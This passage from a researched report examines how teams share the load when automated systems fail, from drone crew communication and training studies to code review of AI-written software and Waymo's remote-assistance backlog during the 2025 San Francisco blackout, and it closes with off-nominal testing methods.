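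Demir, McNeese and Cooke conclude that a team needs some flexibility but not too much. The experiment cannot separate the effect of flexibility from that of skill, because the moderately flexible crews were also the only ones with an expert pilot. An expert might make a crew both more successful and moderately flexible, without the flexibility causing the success.

The last mission of the third experiment included a display failure, an AI failure and a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory while sending false reports. In one crew, everyone wrote more during each failure, and they overcame all three. The other crew communicated more during the display failure and repaired it, but its navigator sent nothing during the AI failure, and the crew overcame neither that nor the attack. The crews' determinism was 48% and 54% respectively, too close to support much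 of a conclusion. The review describes the more successful crew as the more rigid one, although its percentage was lower.

Crews also need more than new ways of communicating. Lematta counted non-routine messages that had new content or a new pairing of sender and receiver. High-performing crews averaged 46 a mission, medium-performing crews 22 and low-performing crews 36. The difference between the groups met a threshold of .10 but not the usual .05 (p = .053). If it is real, the low-performing crews improvised more than the medium-performing crews and still did worse, perhaps because their new messages came at bad moments or contained nothing useful.

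### What training changed

If one member's habits spread to the rest of a team, a well-behaved AI pilot might teach a crew to communicate better. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 30 new crews in the same simulator. Every crew studied slides for half an hour, flew a 40-minute practice mission, and then flew five missions, the last four with failures. Ten crews received each kind of training:

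- Control training covered the basic task.
- Coordination training used a pilot that sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The slides also encouraged people to share such information.
- Calibration training told people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.

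Coordination training improved crews' chances of overcoming AI failures compared with control training (p = .024), but made no difference to display failures. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with display failures and calibration training to help with AI failures, and neither prediction was right. The crews with coordination training also photographed targets more efficiently than the control crews, and they shared more information for each request they made than either of the other groups.

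Calibration training kept trust steadier by one measure. After the last mission, crews who had received it agreed more strongly than the others that they had trusted the pilot. A longer trust questionnaire showed no such effect, and the trained crews were no better at overcoming failures. Crews in this simulator had no alternative to the pilot, so they could do little with a more accurate idea of its limits. That knowledge might matter more where people can choose between relying on a system and doing the work themselves.

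Johnson and colleagues think coordination training did not help with display failures because it strengthened routine exchanges, while a display failure requires unusual ones. In one failure, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot and had to pass them through the navigator. Trained crews had practised sending the right information promptly, but not by another route. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and with ten crews in each group the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

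The gain still required only slightly different slides and a single practice mission in which the pilot shared information more readily. The pilot returned to its ordinary script in later missions, so the benefit came from what the participants had learned.

### Making repairs cheaper

An AI system should confirm instructions, but confirming every one can take more time than it saves. Suppose a confirmation takes five seconds to read and a misunderstanding delays the team by two minutes. If the system misunderstands one instruction in ten, ten confirmations take 50 seconds and can save 120. If it misunderstands one in a hundred, a hundred confirmations take more than eight minutes and can save only two minutes. In that case, the system should confirm only instructions where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, such as a change of target or dose.

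When a system loses some of its data, it should request the missing readings from the person who has them. This replaces a general alarm with a single question to one person. The AI pilot's requests for missing readings probably help explain why crews coped better with display failures.

When several people could correct a system, the team should decide beforehand who will do it, and that person should tell the others when they start. This takes one message and prevents the system from getting either no instructions or contradictory ones.

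Teams also need to practise communicating outside their routine. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which disrupting all-human teams' usual coordination during training prepared them for new conditions. A ward could do this in 15 minutes by switching off one monitor during an exercise and asking staff to get the missing readings from each other. They would learn who has which information and whom everybody turns to first.

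## Why the load falls on the person others depend on

Most teams have someone everyone turns to first. On a hospital ward it may be the charge nurse, and in a software company the developer who understands the oldest part of the code. When an automated system fails, that person is likely to get more of the repair work than anyone else, and often has the least time for it.

The person others depend on holds a core role, a concept from Humphrey, Morgeson and Mannor's *Developing a Theory of the Strategic Core of Teams* (2009). Most of the team's work passes through a core role, and most other members depend on it. Reliable Plant's *Investing in core role holders leads to successful teams*, a news item about the study, explains that people in core roles encounter more of a team's problems than others do. The theory is about team performance and does not deal with machine failures, but someone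 who meets more problems in ordinary work will probably meet more after a failure too.

A core role need not be senior. In the Arizona drone crews, the photographer helped repair every kind of display failure.

### What makes a core role vulnerable

People in core roles usually have the least spare capacity. Work passes through them all day, so a failure adds work when they are already near their limit.

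They also know the most about the task, so colleagues ask them first, even about things somebody else could answer. This makes sense for each colleague, because asking the best-informed person one question is quicker than asking other people two or three.

As a result, everyone's questions go to the same person. By the earlier figures for writing and reading a message, a question and its answer take each person 15 seconds. When four colleagues ask a question, each spends 15 seconds, but the person they ask spends a minute and is interrupted four times.

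When somebody in a core role, such as a team lead, stops to fix a fault, they also delay everyone waiting for their decision or approval, whereas another colleague would mostly delay their own work.

The dependence can grow over time, because somebody who answers every question learns what everyone is doing and so becomes the best person to ask next time.

### The lead and the colleague

Whether a repair overloads someone depends on their spare capacity. Suppose a team lead has 45 minutes of work in each hour and a colleague has 25. A system fails, and the repair takes 20 minutes. Doing it would give the lead 65 minutes of work in that hour, while the colleague would have 45 and still have 15 minutes free.

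The lead can absorb a repair of at most 15 minutes, while the colleague can absorb one of up to 35 minutes. A manager who looked only at the total would see no problem, because together the two people have 120 minutes in which to do 90 minutes of work, including the repair.

The lead needs the first 20 minutes of the next hour to clear the extra five minutes of work, because that hour brings another 45 minutes' worth and leaves 15 to spare.

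Now suppose three other people each need a decision from the lead at some point during the repair. If the lead finishes the repair first, the three wait an average of ten minutes each, and the team loses up to 30 minutes of their time. Each will probably also ask how long the repair will take. If each question takes two minutes of the lead's time, the repair lasts 26 minutes and the average wait rises to 13. The lead now has 71 minutes of work, and the backlog lasts 44 minutes into the next hour. Until it clears, the lead has no spare time for a second failure.

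These figures are close to a worst case because they are based on the assumption that the lead cannot postpone anything and the people waiting have nothing else to do.

### Commanders and a decision aid

Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, compared how people in different roles benefited from the same automated help. Twenty-eight US soldiers, in two teams of 14, fought ten simulated missions per team over five days. Each team had two squads of three drivers, three gunners and a commander, and each squad operated one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. The commander tracked the state of the vehicles and who was doing what, and directed the squad by calling set manoeuvres.

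In half the missions, the teams had a decision aid. It alerted them when switching tasks or calling a manoeuvre might help, and they could use a tool to reassign tasks among themselves, for example from driving one robotic vehicle to keeping watch for another.

After each mission the soldiers rated their workload. Mullins and Fiore combined these ratings with the time the team took to finish the mission, using a score called cognitive efficiency:

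cognitive efficiency = standardised team performance − standardised workload

A standardised value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose a team finishes a mission one standard deviation faster than average, so its performance is +1. A gunner whose workload was half a standard deviation below average scores 1.5, and a commander whose workload was half a standard deviation above average scores 0.5. A positive score means the team did well relative to the effort that person reported.

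Efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher with the aid. Drivers and gunners gained similar amounts, but commanders gained much less (β = −.47, p = .013). Everyone on a team shared the same mission time, so the gap between roles can only come from the workload ratings, meaning the aid reduced commanders' workload less than the others'. Mullins and Fiore suggest that commanders still had to judge each of the aid's suggestions before passing it on to the squad.

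The researchers assigned roles at random within each squad, so the gap is unlikely to reflect commanders being older or more expert. But a randomly chosen commander does not necessarily know the most, so the study leaves out one of the reasons core roles are vulnerable.

There were only four commanders, so one unusual person could account for much of the difference between roles. That difference was also not significant in the final statistical model, which allowed the aid's effect to vary by both team and role. The aid's effect did differ between the two teams in that model. The team whose members knew each other less well improved from −.70 to .00, and the other team only from −.27 to −.07. Mullins and Fiore still conclude that commanders benefited less, but this is better treated as a hypothesis. The aid never failed, so the experiment tested only which roles get relief from working automation.

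### Automation that relieves somebody else

A larger experiment supports the general point that automation reduces the workload of the people whose task it takes over. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, put 240 people into 40 teams of six, each driving a simulated convoy of three cars. Each car had a driver and a lookout. Everyone searched for target objects, and the lookouts also watched for matches in a stream of shapes on a tablet. In some drives, the cars drove themselves, and in some, the lead car's lookout got an alert when a computer detected the target.

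The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Drivers, no assistance | Drivers, self-driving cars | Lookouts, no assistance | Lookouts, self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 52 | 46 | 64 | 64 |
| Effort | 50 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| Demand of monitoring performance | 58 | 39 | 56 | 56 |

Workload fell only for the drivers, who already found the work less demanding. The lookouts' overall workload stayed about the same in every condition, even when one of them had the detection alerts.

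The gap between the lookouts' and drivers' load ratings widened because the drivers' load fell, while the lookouts' did not rise. The ratings therefore do not support Stevenson's conclusion that automation "shifts more burden onto the Lookouts". Most of the participants were civilians with an average age of 25, and only three had served in the military, so trained crews might share the work differently.

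The result still matters for failures, although lookouts were not core roles in the full sense, except perhaps the lead car's lookout, who led the search. If an organisation automates the work of people around a busy lead, the lead will be at least as busy when the automation fails, and the people with time to spare will be those whose work was automated.

### Who reviews the code that AI writes

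The best evidence from real workplaces on how AI changes the load of experienced staff comes from software teams. These staff review work rather than take over from a failed system, but reviewing also involves noticing errors in an automated system's output and getting them fixed. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which someone else normally checks before they are merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

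The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but only about 1.6 times as many per reviewer.

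Much of the added reviewing was also shallow. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author.

He and colleagues did not break the reviewing down by seniority, so they cannot say whether the most experienced developers did most of it. But they found that a few people reviewed far more than everyone else, enough to distort the averages. These may have been the developers others depended on, but the data don't confirm it.

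In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) do identify who took on the extra work, though in volunteer projects and with an older tool. They studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, launched as a preview in June 2021. The preview supported only some programming languages, so they compared contributors who mainly used those languages with contributors who used others.

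The tool helped newcomers produce more work, which the people who knew the projects best had to check. After it launched, the least active contributors made 43.5% more changes and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Submissions also needed 2.4% more rework before a project accepted them. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own coding activity fell by 19%.

This is the closest evidence that extra work from AI falls on core roles, but the increase in reviewing was modest. The 19% drop in coding was much larger, so the extra reviewing may not explain all of it. The two groups of languages could also have diverged for other reasons. Today's agents write whole pull requests on their own, which probably adds more reviewing than Copilot's suggestions did in 2021.

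### When nobody does the review

Some of the extra reviewing doesn't happen. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

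Core developers also seem to take only a slightly larger part in the discussion than peripheral developers, according to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), which studied 9,427 pull requests written by agents.

Skipping reviews lightens a lead's load at first. If more faults get through as a result, the lead may have to repair them later without having seen the code before. He et al. found no sign of this in the company they studied, where developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. But not every defect leads to a reversal, and some take longer than a few months to appear.

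Giving some of the lead's checking to an AI reviewer may not reduce the lead's workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the 2025 launch of GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Reviews of pull requests from people became more efficient, but pull requests from bots took longer to review. Projects that adopted the tool also received more pull requests, and their maintainers' workload rose. Maintainers still made the final decision on every pull request, much as the army commanders still had to judge each suggestion from their decision aid. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews, though people with the most to review may also have been the most likely to try it.

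### No direct test of takeover load

No published experiment appears to have measured how the load of a takeover divides among the roles in a team. Stevenson told drivers to be ready to take back control but reported no failure. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, analysed workload by role in drone crews but varied the workload directly instead of making a system fail. The later Arizona experiments did include failures, but the researchers have not reported each role's workload during those failures.

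The claim that takeovers fall hardest on core roles is therefore an inference. It combines a theory about which roles encounter the most problems, the reasoning that busier people have less spare capacity, and studies of automation that was working. The reasoning about capacity holds wherever the lead is busier than everyone else. It is less certain that failures reach the lead first, because a team with clear procedures may send them to whoever is on duty, who would then carry the load.

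### The case for letting the expert do it

There is a good argument that the best-informed person should handle the failure, even when they are busy. An expert diagnoses faster, makes fewer mistakes and needs no briefing. The less experienced of the two co-pilots took the controls on Air France 447. When a patient's blood pressure is falling, it would be wrong to protect the senior nurse's schedule by waiting for a junior nurse to work out the dose.

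The argument is strongest when harm grows by the minute or the cause is obscure, and many failures meet neither condition. If the colleague in the example needs 30 minutes for a repair that takes the lead 20, the system is down ten minutes longer, but three people avoid waiting an average of ten minutes each. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm ten more minutes without the system would do.

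The expert's advantage also lies mainly in diagnosis and judgement. A lead who spends three minutes identifying the fault and choosing a remedy can often leave the rest to someone else.

Always giving failures to the lead also makes the team more dependent on the lead. Bainbridge pointed out that plant operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it. Similarly, a colleague who has never repaired the system will take longer to fix it when the lead is ill. Teams can let colleagues handle the slow, low-risk failures while the lead watches, so that more than one person can deal with a serious one.

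### Three ways to protect the lead

A team can name a deputy who handles certain failures, hand over the lead's routine work before the lead starts the repair, or keep questions away from the lead. The table applies these options to the example, assuming that handing over 15 minutes of routine work takes a three-minute briefing, and that a deputy needs 30 minutes for the repair and asks the lead two questions that take two minutes each.

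| Arrangement | Lead's work in the hour | Colleague's work in the hour | Do others wait for the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead repairs without help | 71 minutes | 25 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague answers the team's questions | 65 minutes | 31 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague takes over routine work | 59 minutes | 43 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague does both | 53 minutes | 49 minutes | Yes |
| Colleague repairs as deputy | 49 minutes | 59 minutes | No |

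Shielding takes the least effort, but in this example it still leaves the lead with more than an hour's work. The person answering questions also has to recognise and pass on any message that could change the repair, such as a report that a second system is failing. Posting a short progress update every few minutes prevents many of the questions, much as shared voice channels did for the shuttle controllers.

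Handing over routine work suits failures that only the lead can repair. The lead should do this before starting the repair, because afterwards they have to keep both jobs in mind while explaining one of them. The task must also be quick to explain. If a 15-minute task needs an eight-minute briefing, the lead saves seven minutes, but the briefing uses 16 minutes of the two people's combined time. A nurse can prepare by keeping a short written note on each patient, so that a colleague can take over a patient without a long explanation.

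Of the three, only a deputy removes the wait for the lead. However, the repair is slower and takes more work overall, 108 minutes in the example compared with 96 when the lead repairs alone. The deputy also needs access, training and regular practice, which the organisation has to pay for before anything fails. The best candidate is often somebody whose usual work the automation does, like the drivers in Stevenson's convoy, because that person is likely to have time to spare. But if that automation is what fails, the deputy loses the spare time at the same moment.

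Nobody appears to have compared these remedies in an experiment, so teams have to rely on reasoning and what they know about their own work. They can learn more by recording, after each failure, who did the repair, who was waiting for that person and for how long. Shielding takes so little effort that it makes sense in almost any failure that the lead has to repair. Training a deputy is worthwhile when the same kind of failure keeps returning, provided that failures come one at a time, which remote operators of whole vehicle fleets cannot count on.

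## Staffing for failures that arrive together

A team with a trained deputy can usually cope with one failure at a time. But people who supervise a fleet of driverless cars or drones may have dozens of machines stop within minutes for the same reason, which is more than a deputy can handle.

### How many systems one person can supervise

One person can look after several systems if each runs by itself most of the time. Robotics researchers call the largest number a person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it with a short formula:

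systems per person = (time a system runs unattended ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a delivery robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of a supervisor's time, the supervisor can help nine other robots for a minute each while it runs. One supervisor can therefore handle 10 robots (9 ÷ 1 + 1). On rougher ground, the robot might run for only 3 minutes and then need 3 minutes of help, so one supervisor could handle only 2 (3 ÷ 3 + 1). A supervisor with ten robots would then have eight too many, even though none of them has broken down.

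The formula gives a maximum. A supervisor with ten robots is busy every minute, and the robots have to take turns needing help, because if two need it at once, one waits. If catching up on each robot's situation takes the supervisor an extra half minute each time, the maximum falls to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or 7 robots.

Research estimates vary, as expected from the formula. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite studies in which a second vehicle improved performance at tracking targets but three or more became hard to manage. They also cite a study in which people controlling four simulated drones were overloaded for most of the mission, particularly when they had to communicate. The pilots in the NASA wildfire study also had four drones, but their workload was low. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot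 Autonomy*, cite a range of four to eight partly autonomous robots per person. Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, noted that a single vehicle such as the Predator military drone typically needed several operators.

Robotaxi companies have many more vehicles per remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. This ratio is possible because the staff do not watch the cars. They answer questions that a car's software sends when it is uncertain, and the software can use or reject their advice.

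Under the formula, a car would have to run for at least 21 minutes between questions if all 3,000 cars were driving and each question took 30 seconds. The real interval is not public. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to answer.

Josten (2026) warns in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, that remote ship operators can lose manual skill like other supervisors. The two collisions he opens with involved warships with crews on board, so they provide little evidence about remote operation. The formula doesn't account for this possible loss of skill. If ships need help less often, the number one person can supervise rises, but that person also gets less practice at helping.

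### When the requests have one cause

A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars has ten remote operators. Each request takes 30 seconds, so one operator can answer 120 an hour and ten can answer 1,200. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every five hours. The fleet therefore sends 600 an hour, which keeps the operators busy half the time. If the requests are independent, there will rarely be more than about 675 in an hour, so ten operators seem to be enough.

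If a blackout knocks out the traffic lights and each car needs help once an hour, 3,000 requests arrive each hour. The operators can still answer only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour.

| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins the queue now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 1 hour 30 minutes |

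If the lights come back after an hour and requests return to 600 an hour, the operators can work through the backlog at only 600 an hour, so clearing it takes three more hours.

An annual average hides all of this, because one such hour in a year raises it only from 600 requests an hour to about 600.3. Staffing by averages works when failures are independent, but cars in one city share a power grid, a mobile network and the weather, and they also share their software. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars on 30 November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the remote staff still numbered 70, each would by then have been responsible for about 64 cars.

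The table doesn't account for the fact that a waiting car cannot send another request, so the real backlog would grow more slowly as more of the fleet stopped. But stopped cars also get in the way of others, which makes the backlog grow faster. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in images of the San Francisco blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. He suspected that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would, but he called this speculation and had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system.

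### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also produced "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Some cars stood still while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, and said it had worked well in smaller outages.

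Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some lights were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose far above their usual volume. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

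Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to move the rest by hand. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, because only 829 cars were there.

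City records show that the delay affected dispatchers and emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. The agency warns that the city does not keep these records to measure the effect of driverless cars, which is hard to separate from the effect of the outage.

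Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. So the same event overwhelmed both the people helping the cars and those who should have helped the firefighters. Much of the work then passed to dispatchers, whom every emergency crew in the city depends on.

### Was it a failure of management?

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, saw no sign that the cars' software had failed, Fortune reported. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have problems, and that an earthquake could have left thousands of them blocking the roads.

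Waymo stopped the service within an hour of the surge, which partly defends the company, but the city's records show that the trouble began earlier. A Waymo was blocking the road when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began ringing the hotline at about 3 p.m. Around then, Waymo was already calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Koopman made his criticism before these details were public, and they mostly support it. The company knew that lights were out five hours before the surge and that dark lights produced requests.

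The city's worst period also came after the suspension. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., when cars already on the road still had to finish their trips, find parking or return to their depots through the same dark intersections.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

To handle blackouts, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager said at the March hearing that cars in a marked region need not contact remote staff about dead lights at all. The company also said it had trained its hotline staff further and created a way to rank problems by urgency. It declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had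 for each car in operation, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

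The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatchers most of their time on hold. It does not shorten the queue of cars, and a company that moved operators from that queue to the telephones would lengthen it. The department's summary mentions qualifications and training for remote staff but no minimum number of them. The final rules also set lower requirements for remote assistants than the first proposal did. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that only people who drive a vehicle remotely need a special permit, while remote assistants need a driving licence.

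Companies must now also report stranded cars, including whether several stopped at once. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines these narrowly, as cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. At most about 60 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would have counted. The reports would omit a car that blocks an intersection for twenty minutes and drives on when an operator answers, though such stops matter most for judging whether a company has enough remote staff.

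San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies rehearse with city agencies. Senator Markey called for a federal safety investigation and said he was preparing legislation on remote operators.

### Four ways to prepare, and what they cost

An organisation can add staff, design systems that request less help, make them stop safely without help, or withdraw them early. The table applies each option to the invented fleet.

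| Choice | Effect in the blackout | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 more operators, who start after 30 minutes | The backlog stops growing at 900 cars | Pay and training for people the fleet rarely needs |
| Cars settle four in five requests themselves | Requests stay at 600 an hour, with no backlog | Nobody checks 2,400 decisions an hour |
| Cars pull over after two minutes without an answer | The backlog grows, but away from traffic | Stranded passengers, and a need for kerb space and collection crews |
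| The company suspends service 10 minutes into the surge | About 300 cars are waiting when the withdrawal starts | Lost journeys, including some after false alarms |

Extra staff are the most flexible choice because they help with any kind of failure, but they have to arrive quickly. In the example, 25 operators can answer 3,000 requests an hour, which keeps pace with new requests but doesn't reduce the backlog of 900 cars. Clearing that backlog in an hour and a half would take 30 operators. Keeping 25 on every shift would avoid the delay, but on an ordinary day each would have 12 minutes of work an hour and would be as poorly prepared as any supervisor with too little to do.

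Hurried or unpractised operators also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Not every operator can do every job. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. Additional general staff would not have helped when a car needed moving.

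During a surge, the easiest remedy is to reduce the number of requests that reach the operator. Robinson and colleagues describe a team of robots that searched caves and tunnels for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. The detectors raised so many false alarms that sending them all would have overwhelmed the one operator. Instead, each robot's onboard software tracked objects and merged repeated sightings before reporting them, which greatly reduced the number of reports without making the detectors less sensitive.

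Waymo's change is riskier, because it removes a check instead of a duplicate. If a remote worker would have corrected one in 1,200 of the crossings that the cars now make alone, 2,400 unchecked requests an hour would lead to two bad crossings an hour, which the company has to weigh against hundreds of blocked intersections. To do that, it needs to know how often a remote worker's answer differed from what the software would have done. Waymo must have this figure for past requests, but neither of its accounts of the blackout includes it. The change also covers only foreseen causes, so marking a region as blacked out does not help a car that cannot understand a flooded street.

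A safe stop limits the harm when nobody answers, whatever the cause. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars will typically pull off the road if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. But a car can connect to the remote service and still wait in a queue, as Waymo's cars did during the blackout, some of them in intersections. Smith argues that pausing in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as a safe stop, and wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum.

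In the invented fleet, a car that requests help more than 80 seconds into the surge waits more than two minutes, so most cars that requested help would end up at the kerb. They would need hundreds of parking spaces, and Markey's office notes that a car may need advice even to reach one. Some systems have no safe way to stop. A drone can land only where there is room, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on a pump needs the pump to keep running.

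Koopman favoured early withdrawal. In the example, waiting 55 minutes after the surge began, as Waymo did, would leave about 1,650 cars in the queue instead of 300. But when a company suspends its service, it loses fares and people lose transport during an emergency, when trains may have stopped too. A company that withdraws at every brief surge will also strand passengers unnecessarily.

A partial withdrawal is less disruptive than a full one. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed with California's regulator to halve its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency crews. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered Waymo off its freeways after problems at construction zones. The company then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway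 rides in all markets*). A company facing a blackout could similarly refuse new trips in districts without power and let the cars already there finish theirs.

Where a safe stop is possible, the first priority should be cars that can pull over without help, because a company can never be sure of having enough operators. Withdrawing part of the fleet early is a good second measure, and needs little more than a threshold and someone with the authority to act on it. In the invented fleet, the threshold would be 1,200 requests an hour, the rate at which a backlog begins. The total should include requests of every kind. The alert Waymo describes reacts to requests about dead traffic lights, so a surge with another cause might not trigger it.

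## Testing whether a person can take over

Having enough operators on duty does not show that any of them could take over in time. An organisation can test this by making the system fail on purpose, in a simulator or another setting where nobody can be hurt, and timing the operators' responses.

Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, describe a method they used in two experiments with pilots taxiing simulated aircraft. They had seen engineers make opposite mistakes in such tests. One was reluctant to include any failures because they might spoil the data on normal use. Two others, who were testing alerting systems, put an alert in every run or in about 90% of runs to avoid wasting simulator time. Engineers can't learn about takeovers from a test without failures, and people who meet an alert in almost every run will expect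 the next one.

### Choosing what will fail

Foyle and Hooey sort unexpected events into four classes. They asked experts and future users to give examples of each class and rate how critical each example was. The table gives one event from their experiments for each class, with an invented equivalent for a nurse's infusion pump.

| What goes wrong | Taxiing experiments | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
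| The surroundings or the work change | Stop lights appear on the taxiway | The patient starts to bleed |
| Another person makes a mistake | The controller sends the aircraft to the wrong concourse | The pharmacy sends a syringe of the wrong strength |
| Other equipment fails | The moving map leaves out a crossing aircraft that the airport's sensors did not detect | The pressure sensor reads too high, so the pump cuts the dose |
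| The system under test fails | The captain's head-up display shows a wrong route | The pump delivers nothing but displays a normal flow |

A test should include at least one failure that sets off no alarm and at least one that makes the system report something false. Otherwise it measures only how people respond to correct alarms. In one test, the captain's head-up display showed the wrong route. The first officer couldn't see that display, but a map that both pilots could see showed a different route, so the crew had to compare the two. One first officer sharply told his captain to communicate more.

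AI systems can go wrong in ways that a list of broken parts would leave out. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest asking six questions about a system's output:

- How often is it unacceptable?
- Do the errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same answer?
- Can a small change in the input change the answer a lot?
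- Does the system report correctly how sure it is?
- Does it get worse gradually or suddenly near the limits of its design?

Testers can use each question to choose a failure to inject. In one example, an invented aid recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It might change its recommendation too often for them to follow, or they might take too long to understand it. The questions are meant for analysing a design on paper, and their source does not show that they catch more problems than other checklists.

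### Running the test

1. Train people to use the system, and teach them any response they could not guess. Foyle and Hooey let pilots practise with the stop lights, because these are not standardised and a pilot might not have known to brake. They advise against including a crossing aircraft in training, since anyone would brake for one and practice would only teach pilots to expect it.
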